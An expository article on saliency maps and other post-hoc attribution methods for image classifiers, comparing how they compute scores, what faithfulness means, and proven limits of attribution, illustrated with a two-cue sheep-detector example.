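# Saliency maps and other post-hoc explanations: why they are not always faithful, and how they still reveal model failures

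## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map marks which parts of a picture mattered to a machine learning model's output. Each pixel or region gets a score, and the scores usually appear as a heat map over the original photograph, with high scores in bright colours. Engineers use these maps to check what a trained model responds to, and a clinician may see one beside a computer's reading of a scan. Vision scientists use the same term for a different kind of map, which shows the places that draw a person's gaze.

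Most of the models discussed here are image classifiers or object detectors. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(x)$ from the pixel values $x$ of a picture for every class $c$ on a fixed list, such as "sheep" or "tractor". Its answer is the class with the highest score. An object detector outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score, so one photograph of a field may produce six boxes marked "sheep". A saliency map for a classifier explains one class score, and a map for a detector explains the output for one box.

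Both are usually deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training rather than from a programmer. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a small image classifier with just under 10 million settings, about a sixth as many as a well-known network from two years before. Even with all of a network's settings printed out, nobody can tell from them why it labelled this photograph "sheep". A model whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow is called a black-box model, as is one whose owner keeps the computation secret.

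A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's predictions that a separate method produces after training. It may be a written sentence, a simple surrogate model fitted to imitate the original, or a set of attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. A saliency map is a set of attributions for pixels or regions. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model that people can understand from the start, though Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it.

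### How the methods compute their scores

The common methods differ mainly in which change to the input they consider. The simplest considers a tiny one. It uses the gradient, the list of rates at which a score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier that anyone could read. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with weights

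$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these weights in one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three weights, one per colour channel, and the map shows the largest in absolute value. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a bright pixel as one that needs to change least to affect the score most. Because the map drops the sign, it does not show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score.

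Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image so slightly that a person would see no difference, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the $n$ gradient maps $M_c$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

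Judging by eye, they settled on noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

The gradient has another weakness, which averaging over close neighbours does not cure. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the operation, standard in neural networks, that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 only because $x$ has risen. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

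$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum of 20 to 300 gradients approximates the integral.

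Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, a problem that Smilkov and colleagues describe for any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. The 2017 paper also presented Integrated Gradients as the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and provides four new sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

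Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, alters the backward pass itself. In ordinary backpropagation a signal passes back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward. The guided version also blocks the signal wherever the signal is negative. If $f$ is the forward input to the ReLU and $R$ the signal arriving from the layer above, the part that gets through is

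$$\mathbf{1}[f > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\cdot R$$

Guided backpropagation discards the parts of the signal that would lower the activity under study, which leaves sharp, detailed images. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient. It is therefore hard to name a change to the photograph whose effect these numbers measure.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. Late in a convolutional network, the usual type for images, the picture has become a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, use that average as the map's weight, and add the weighted maps together:

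$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. For two networks that were standard at the time, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph, which produces the soft blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

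Occlusion measures a region's importance by covering it, without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a region $r$ is the drop, $S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$. They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object or only uses its surroundings. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

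LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate model near one input. For a photograph, the software cuts the picture into patches, makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is blank, $f(z)$ is the black box's score for that copy, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The fitted $w_i$ are the attributions.

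SHAP borrows the Shapley value from the theory of how to share costs and winnings. Put the $n$ features in some order, start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and note how much the score $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{features before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\big]$$

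These values satisfy completeness too. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, $n$ is 10,000. That gives too many orders to evaluate, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so practical versions sample the orders or use patches instead of single pixels. Features that have not yet been added need a stand-in value, which SHAP typically draws from the training data.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) sort these methods by how far from the input they examine the model's behaviour. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME approximate the model near the input, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients also use its behaviour at a baseline that may be very different from the input. The methods also differ in the access they require. Those that use gradients need the network's internals, whereas occlusion and LIME only need to submit images and read the scores,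 so an outsider can use them on a model whose internals are secret.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

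An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If a developer trains a second program on human-written examples to justify each prediction in a sentence, its output will sound like good human reasons because the training rewards that, but nothing ties it to the first model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted commas and make better decisions as a result, even though every map misrepresents what the model relied on. So an improvement in users' decisions is no evidence of faithfulness. The difference matters in some settings, such as court, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the actual grounds of the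 prediction.

A less familiar case is an explanation that is faithful but unpersuasive. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that one could regard the complete description of a model as its only fully faithful explanation, but a printout of millions of numbers would persuade nobody. The speckle in gradient maps may be a milder example. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that it came from meaningless local variation in the derivatives, but they allowed that pixels scattered across the image might really be central to the network's decision, in which case the speckled map would be faithful.

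Smilkov and colleagues had no record of the model's true reasons to compare their maps with, so they judged the maps partly by visual coherence, for instance whether the highlights fell only on the object and not on the background. This tests plausibility, and it would reward the wrong map if the classifier really does use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues saw the same problem with scoring a map by how much of it falls inside a box around the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not rely on human judgment at all, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

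They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, a better aim is to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. That work is unfinished, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can only measure it indirectly, using measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

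Part of the difficulty is in defining faithfulness, because "what the model relied on" can refer to several different facts, even for a very small model.

### A sheep detector with two cues

Take a sheep detector so simple that there is nothing hidden in it. It measures the evidence from the animal, $a$, and the evidence from the grass, $g$, and its score is the larger of the two:

$$\text{score} = \max(a, g)$$

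In a photograph of a sheep in a meadow, $a = 0.9$ and $g = 1.0$, so the score is 1.0. Removing a cue sets its value to 0. The methods give different scores even though we know exactly how this detector works.

| Method | Animal | Grass | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | How fast does the score change if this cue changes very slightly? |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | How fast does it change on average, over slightly different photographs? |
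| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | If both cues grow from nothing in step, which of them drives the rise? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.1 | How far does the score fall if this cue alone disappears? |
| Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.55 | How much does this cue add on average, if the cues arrive in random order? |

The gradient is (0, 1) because the grass is ahead: a nudge to $g$ moves the score by the same amount, and a nudge to $a$ does nothing. With random noise on both cues the animal comes out ahead in about 24 percent of the copies, and in those the gradient is (1, 0), which gives the SmoothGrad row. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 1.0) the grass leads all the way and collects the entire rise. (The sharp corner in the max function does not distort this, since Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients gives matching results for smooth approximations of such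 functions.)

For occlusion, covering the animal leaves $\max(0, 1.0) = 1.0$, a drop of 0, and covering the grass leaves $\max(0.9, 0) = 0.9$, a drop of 0.1. The Shapley values average each part's contribution over the two possible orders of adding them. If the animal is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the grass contributes 0.1. If the grass is added first, it contributes 1.0 and the animal contributes 0. The Shapley values are therefore 0.45 for the animal and 0.55 for the grass.

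LIME has no row because its scores depend on a setting, the width of its neighbourhood. This photograph has only four versions, with each cue present or absent. If all four count equally in the fit, LIME returns 0.45 and 0.55, the Shapley values. As the neighbourhood narrows and versions close to the original get more of the weight, the scores approach 0 and 0.1, the occlusion result. An analyst who adjusts the width is therefore changing what the scores measure, perhaps without noticing.

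Each row is a correct answer to its own question, but it can mislead someone who reads it as the answer to another. Removing the grass would lower the score by only 0.1, although a reader might take its gradient of 1 to mean that the score would fall to zero. The detector can recognise a sheep without grass, since the same animal on a bare road would score 0.9, even though the animal's occlusion value is zero. More worryingly, that zero means that the detector still reports a sheep, with a score of 1.0, when the animal is removed and the meadow is empty. The animal's Shapley value of 0.45 is also different from the drop in score caused by removing it, which is zero.

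A map that highlighted the animal and not the grass would be the most plausible, but it would be wrong on every question in the table.

Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley method splits it evenly between the two inputs. They conceded that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Zeiler and Fergus found something similar in a real network that classified a photograph of a car. The strongest feature map in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Both results are correct because they answer different questions about the network.

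Published measurements of faithfulness therefore need careful interpretation. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as their standard and measured how closely other maps matched their ranking of regions in 2,510 images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model. The comparison shows that Grad-CAM agreed more closely with occlusion, though still weakly. It cannot show that guided backpropagation misrepresents the network in other respects, just as a difference from the occlusion result does not make the sheep detector's gradient false.

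Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely before choosing a method. For this detector, a user worried about false alarms in empty fields needs the score with the animal removed, which is 1.0, while one who has to find sheep that have strayed onto a road needs the score with the grass removed, which is 0.9. Each score takes one run to obtain.

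## Why can a simple approximation be wrong about some predictions?

An explanation that a person can read has to leave out most of what a large model computes. Cynthia Rudin (2018) based the best-known argument against post-hoc explanation on this fact, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She was writing about settings such as bail and medicine, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm. By "explanation" she means a surrogate, a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.

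A surrogate that is simpler than the black box must differ from it for some inputs. If it reproduced the black box perfectly, the surrogate could replace it, and the original model would have been interpretable already. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%. Someone who receives a single explanation cannot tell which group it belongs to, so they cannot rely on it. Rudin concludes that they cannot trust the black box either.

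The later steps are weaker than the earlier ones. Anyone who can run both the original model and the surrogate on the input can check whether their outputs match, and discard the explanation if they don't, though a defendant who receives only a printed explanation cannot do this. Testing may also give a hospital good evidence that a model is accurate, even if every explanation of it is poor. But even when the two outputs match, the surrogate might stop matching if the input changed a little, or it might have reached the same output in a different way.

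### The same predictions from different features

Rudin considers that last possibility the more important problem, and it would remain even if a surrogate matched the black box on every prediction. Her example is models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. In her datasets, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a surrogate that predicts arrest because a person is black could match a model's outputs fairly well while misdescribing how the model computes them.

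Rudin thinks something like this happened in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race mattered in that model even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model cannot fit a curved relationship with age, and because race is correlated with age, the race coefficient can reflect part of the age effect that the model misses. She argues only that ProPublica's model could not show that COMPAS uses race, and does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it. A score that ignored race could still treat black and white defendants differently, because it could reflect differences between the groups in age and criminal history.

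*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also traces the problem to correlated variables, and the sheep detector from the previous section can illustrate this. Its score is the larger of $a$, the evidence from the animal, and $g$, the evidence from the grass. Suppose that $g$ is exactly 0.1 higher than $a$ in every photograph an analyst has collected. The detector's score is then always $g$, but the formula $a + 0.1$ reproduces every score using only the evidence from the animal. The analyst could wrongly conclude from the formula that the detector responds only to the animal. A photograph of an empty meadow would reveal the mistake, because the formula gives 0.1 and the detector gives 1.0.

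LIME guards against this by making altered copies of the image, which can remove the grass but keep the animal. But an outsider studying a proprietary score may have only records of past cases, in which the features are already correlated.

SHAP values satisfy completeness, so their sum recovers the prediction, but checking that sum does not show that the individual scores are right. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that a fabricated set of scores with the same total would also pass.

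### An error that moves but does not disappear

The sheep detector example shows where the unavoidable error in LIME's surrogate comes from. The detector scores the four versions of the meadow photograph 1.0 (both cues), 0.9 (animal only), 1.0 (grass only) and 0 (neither). LIME's surrogate is the weighted sum that comes closest to these scores.

If all four versions count equally, the coefficients are the familiar 0.45 for the animal and 0.55 for the grass. An intercept of 0.225 then makes the surrogate's average equal to the detector's average of 0.725:

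$$\hat{f}(z) = 0.225 + 0.45\,z_{\text{animal}} + 0.55\,z_{\text{grass}}$$

The surrogate gives the original photograph a score of 1.225, but the detector's score is 1.0. The surrogate is off by 0.225 on the image it is supposed to explain, and by the same amount on the other three versions.

More data or a better fitting procedure would not help. The exact formula for the four versions is

$$f(z) = 0.9\,z_{\text{animal}} + 1.0\,z_{\text{grass}} - 0.9\,z_{\text{animal}}\,z_{\text{grass}}$$

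and a weighted sum has no place for the last term, which is an interaction: the effect of one cue depends on whether the other is there. Changing how much each version counts in the fit changes where the error falls.

| Version of the photograph | Detector | Surrogate, all versions equal | Surrogate, Shapley weighting | Surrogate, very narrow neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and grass | 1.0 | 1.225 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
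| Animal only | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Grass only | 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.9 |

The Shapley weighting forces the surrogate to match the model on the full photograph and the blank one, which leaves an error of 0.45 on each of the other two images. Its coefficients are the same as in the equal-weight fit, 0.45 and 0.55, and its intercept is zero. The surrogate fitted to the very narrow neighbourhood is right for the original and both of its near neighbours, but it gives a blank image a score of 0.9. In every column the sizes of the errors add up to 0.9, the size of the missing interaction, and no weighted sum can make that total smaller.

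Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that this is a general pattern. They describe an explanation as the simple model $g$ that best approximates the black box $f$ over some set of altered inputs around $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from (the neighbourhood), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. Eight common methods fit this description with a linear $g$. LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP, which computes SHAP values by fitting a weighted sum, all switch features on and off and penalise squared error, but they weight the combinations differently. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and fits the linear model whose slope best matches the slopes of $f$. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result becomes the plain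 gradient. Integrated Gradients dims the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1. The methods gave the sheep detector's two cues different scores because they use different neighbourhoods and penalties.

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple type can achieve over all inputs. For the four versions of the sheep photograph, this minimum is 0.225, and the equal-weight fit achieves it. When the black box is itself of the simple type, the minimum is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is accurate everywhere. Han and colleagues checked this case with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. The gradient and SmoothGrad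 recovered its weights, but LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients returned each weight multiplied by the value of its feature.

With a neural network on the same data, the best method for identifying unimportant features depended on the test. When the researchers set features to zero, methods that remove or scale features did best, so a benchmark that deletes features favours such methods. When they added a little noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best.

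Selbæk and Hammer later tested explanations by using them to reconstruct a model's predictions for cases the explanations had not covered. Across 13 real tabular datasets, they found that the ranking of methods depended on whether the features were correlated. For uncorrelated features, they also proved that the best possible weighted sum of single-feature effects is the sum of the model's partial dependence curves. Each curve gives the average prediction as one feature changes and the rest stay as they are in the data. This sum misses only the interactions between features. In the equal-weight fit to the sheep detector, those interactions account for 29 percent of the variance in the score.

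### How far does "must be wrong" reach?

The argument from simplicity applies only to explanations that imitate the model, and some saliency maps do not. The sheep detector's gradient and occlusion scores, for example, are exact measurements. A simple measurement can still be correct, just as a body temperature can be correct even though it leaves out the rest of the patient. Rudin criticizes saliency maps for a different reason, which is that they leave out how the network uses the region they highlight.

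The gradient can be wrong when someone uses it to predict something other than what it measures. As a surrogate for the detector, it is the formula "score = $g$". This formula is exact while the grass value stays above the animal value, so for any loss of grass up to 0.1. If the grass fades to 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, but the detector still gives 0.9. We can see the limit here because the detector is one line long. The gradient of a real network contains no information about how large a change it stays accurate for.

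*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a user may learn about a model from an exact explanation. In its setup, the user knows the model's prediction for one input and has a list of all the functions the model might be. After receiving the explanation, the user crosses out every function that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less complex as a group than before, as measured by how well they can fit random labels.

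The gradient is as informative as possible to a user who knows that the model is linear, since only one linear function has that value and slope at the input. But it is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because any function on the list can be bent in a tiny region around the input to have the required gradient there, without changing its value at the other points used to measure complexity. The gradient is also uninformative if the user knows only that the model is almost linear but may have small, steep wiggles. An "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction is an extreme case, since it is perfectly faithful but gives the user no new information.

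A developer can therefore avoid giving a false explanation by reporting something narrow enough to be exact, but the user may then learn nothing about any other input. These are worst-case results, like the impossibility theorems that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for attribution scores, and a trained network is not an arbitrary differentiable function. Günther and colleagues also show that gradients become informative if the developer can guarantee either that the model's slopes and curvature are small or that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their analysis concerns tabular data, and they leave its consequences for image classifiers to future work.

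### Faithful enough for a purpose

Scientists routinely use false models, so Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that falsehood alone does not make post-hoc explanations flawed. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists also know that they need another law at high pressure. She contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. Its developers later removed this shortcut because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

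On the theory of idealisation that she applies, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She suggests two ways to test whether an explanation meets this standard. The first is to compare its outputs with those of the black box. The second is to remove the features marked as irrelevant in the explanation and check that the black box still reaches the same decision. She judges that LIME and SHAP do poorly on both tests, although she knew of no experiment that had run the second test directly. For the first test, she cites a 2019 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method approached 85% agreement.

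How demanding these tests are depends on details such as the detector's threshold. Suppose the sheep detector reports a sheep whenever its score exceeds 0.5. The equal-weight surrogate then gives the right yes or no for all four versions, even though it gets every score wrong. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the surrogate misses the sheep on bare ground. The removal test is easy to pass here because the detector still reports a sheep when only the animal or only the grass is removed, so a map that marks either cue as unimportant would pass.

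*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers the fidelity argument by claiming that an imperfect explanation can still provide understanding if its users know where and how it departs from the model. That is true, but the users in Rudin's argument lack this knowledge. Physicists have measured where the ideal gas law fails, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no such record for the network that produced it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, recommend simplified models mainly for teaching trained professionals what a complex system will decide and how it might fail, and are less sure that such models are suitable as explanations.

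Some uses of an explanation tolerate error better than others. An engineer looking for faults can test what a saliency map suggests, so a misleading map wastes only a little time, while a judge has to decide the case without such a test. Rudin herself allows for using post-hoc explanations to find faults. She mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed the problem.

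### Models that need no separate explanation

For high-stakes decisions, though, Rudin wants developers to use models that people can read in the first place. Her main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

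She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and understanding the results helped her team find and correct errors in the data. She also suggests that readable models might exist in many fields, because a finite dataset often permits a large and varied set of models with nearly the best possible accuracy. Such a set probably includes some simple models, though she admits that they may be hard to find.

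Selbæk and Hammer proved a result for uncorrelated features that gives her position some unexpected support. In that case, explaining a black box through separate feature effects loses the same information as fitting a model made only of such effects. The black box can still use interactions between features to make better predictions, but the explanation omits them. So the more a black box gains from interactions, the worse this kind of explanation describes it.

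Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features such as age and prior offences. Individual pixels do not have that kind of meaning, so a short list of rules about them would be useless. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. Early versions were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can inspect the final sum, but the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so someone who sees that it rated two bird heads as similar may not know whether colour, shape or background was the reason.

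*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) objects that researchers have often proposed models as inherently interpretable and later found that the explanations were not faithful. Its example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that researchers once read as a record of which words mattered. A neural network with a readable component therefore needs the same tests as a saliency map. The objection does not apply to a list of three rules, which anyone can check by hand. Also, an auditor who has to examine a model already in use cannot choose a different one.

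### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a scientist with an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it could not conclude how the world works. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model arrives at its predictions in the same way that nature produces the outcomes.

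In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that show the left and right side of the body, and swapping these markers between images confirmed that they influenced the predictions. The maps were therefore faithful, but the networks were relying on something that is not a symptom of COVID-19. The markers could help them tell positive from negative images because the two groups had come from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

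Testing at new hospitals exposed that fault, but it would not expose a misleading feature that accompanied the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin give the example of how patients are positioned for the X-ray. If sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones, a model that relies on posture and a model that relies on the lungs make identical predictions on all available data, and collecting more of the same data will never distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position would, but somebody has to arrange that case or create it by editing an image, and must already know enough about the disease to do so.

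A model could be right about every possible input and still use a different mechanism from nature's, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. Oh and Jin therefore distinguish claims about how something actually works from claims about how it possibly works. An accurate model and a faithful explanation can suggest a possible mechanism worth investigating if it also fits existing theory or can be tested, but they cannot establish the actual mechanism by themselves. This doesn't prevent anyone from relying on the model's predictions.

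Readable models have the same limitation. The CORELS rule list is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful, and a defendant can see exactly why it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man. But this does not show that being 19 causes arrests. The rules could look the same if, for example, police stopped young men more often.

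## What has been proved about the limits of attribution scores?

People often use an attribution score to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In 2021, for example, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study eligibility rules for cancer trials. They took a value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example of how people interpret such scores, and prove that this interpretation is unreliable in general. Their theorem, published in PNAS in 2024, applies to SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other method that is both complete and linear.

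If the baseline is a whole dataset, as it usually is for SHAP, completeness compares the model's output for the input with its average output over that dataset:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f, x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Linearity applies to models without interactions, whose output is a sum of separate functions $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. It requires feature $j$ to get the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the entire model.

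Both sound like reasonable demands. But together they leave no freedom at all when a model has no interactions, because the score has to be

$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j)$$

This formula includes the model's output at the input and at the baseline, but not at points close to the input, which are needed to predict the effect of changing the feature slightly.

### Four models and two scores

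Take models with a single feature $t$, an input of 0.8 and a baseline of 0. The score is then $f(0.8) - f(0)$.

Model A is $\min(2t, 1)$. It rises to 1 at $t = 0.5$ and stays there, so its score is 1, but small changes around the input, $t = 0.8$, don't affect its output. Model B falls in a straight line from 0 at $t = 0$ to −1 at $t = 0.6$, then follows $5(t - 0.8)$ and returns to 0 at the input. Its score is 0, but changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.5. A user who assumes that a higher score means greater sensitivity would be wrong about both models.

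Two more models show that reading the scores the other way round would not help either. One always outputs 0, and the other is the sum of A and B.

| Model | Score | Change in output when $t$ goes from 0.8 to 0.9 | Gradient at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

Each score occurs once with a model that is flat near the input and once with a model that is steep there.

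### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in the language of hypothesis tests. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$. A test is any rule $h$ that takes the attribution scores and returns the probability of answering "yes". Its specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "no", and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "yes". Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst:

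$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that stay flat near the input, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those that change in some specified way. The theorem also allows any other pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a biased coin, answering "yes" with probability $q$, has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1 - q$. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing, and their main theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat it:

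$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A rule can easily do worse. For example, the rule "answer yes if the score is above 0.5" gives the wrong answer for both A and B, so its specificity and sensitivity are both zero.

The theorem needs an assumption about the inputs and another about the models. Feature $j$ must have a continuous range of possible values around the input, and some of the baseline must lie in that range but more than $\delta$ from the input. When the training data serve as the baseline, one such training example is enough. The class of models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

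The proof builds models in the same way as model B. It keeps the behaviour near the input unchanged, attaches a straight line farther out, and tilts the line until the output at the baseline produces whatever score is wanted. For example, a model that follows $5(t - 0.8)$ between 0.7 and 0.9 gets a score of $0 - (-7) = 7$ if the line runs from −0.5 at $t = 0.7$ to −7 at $t = 0$.

We can now build one model that stays flat near the input and one that changes there, both with a score of zero. The rule $h$ receives the same scores for both models, so it returns "yes" with the same probability $q$ for each. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$, which proves the theorem. Any other score would also work, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

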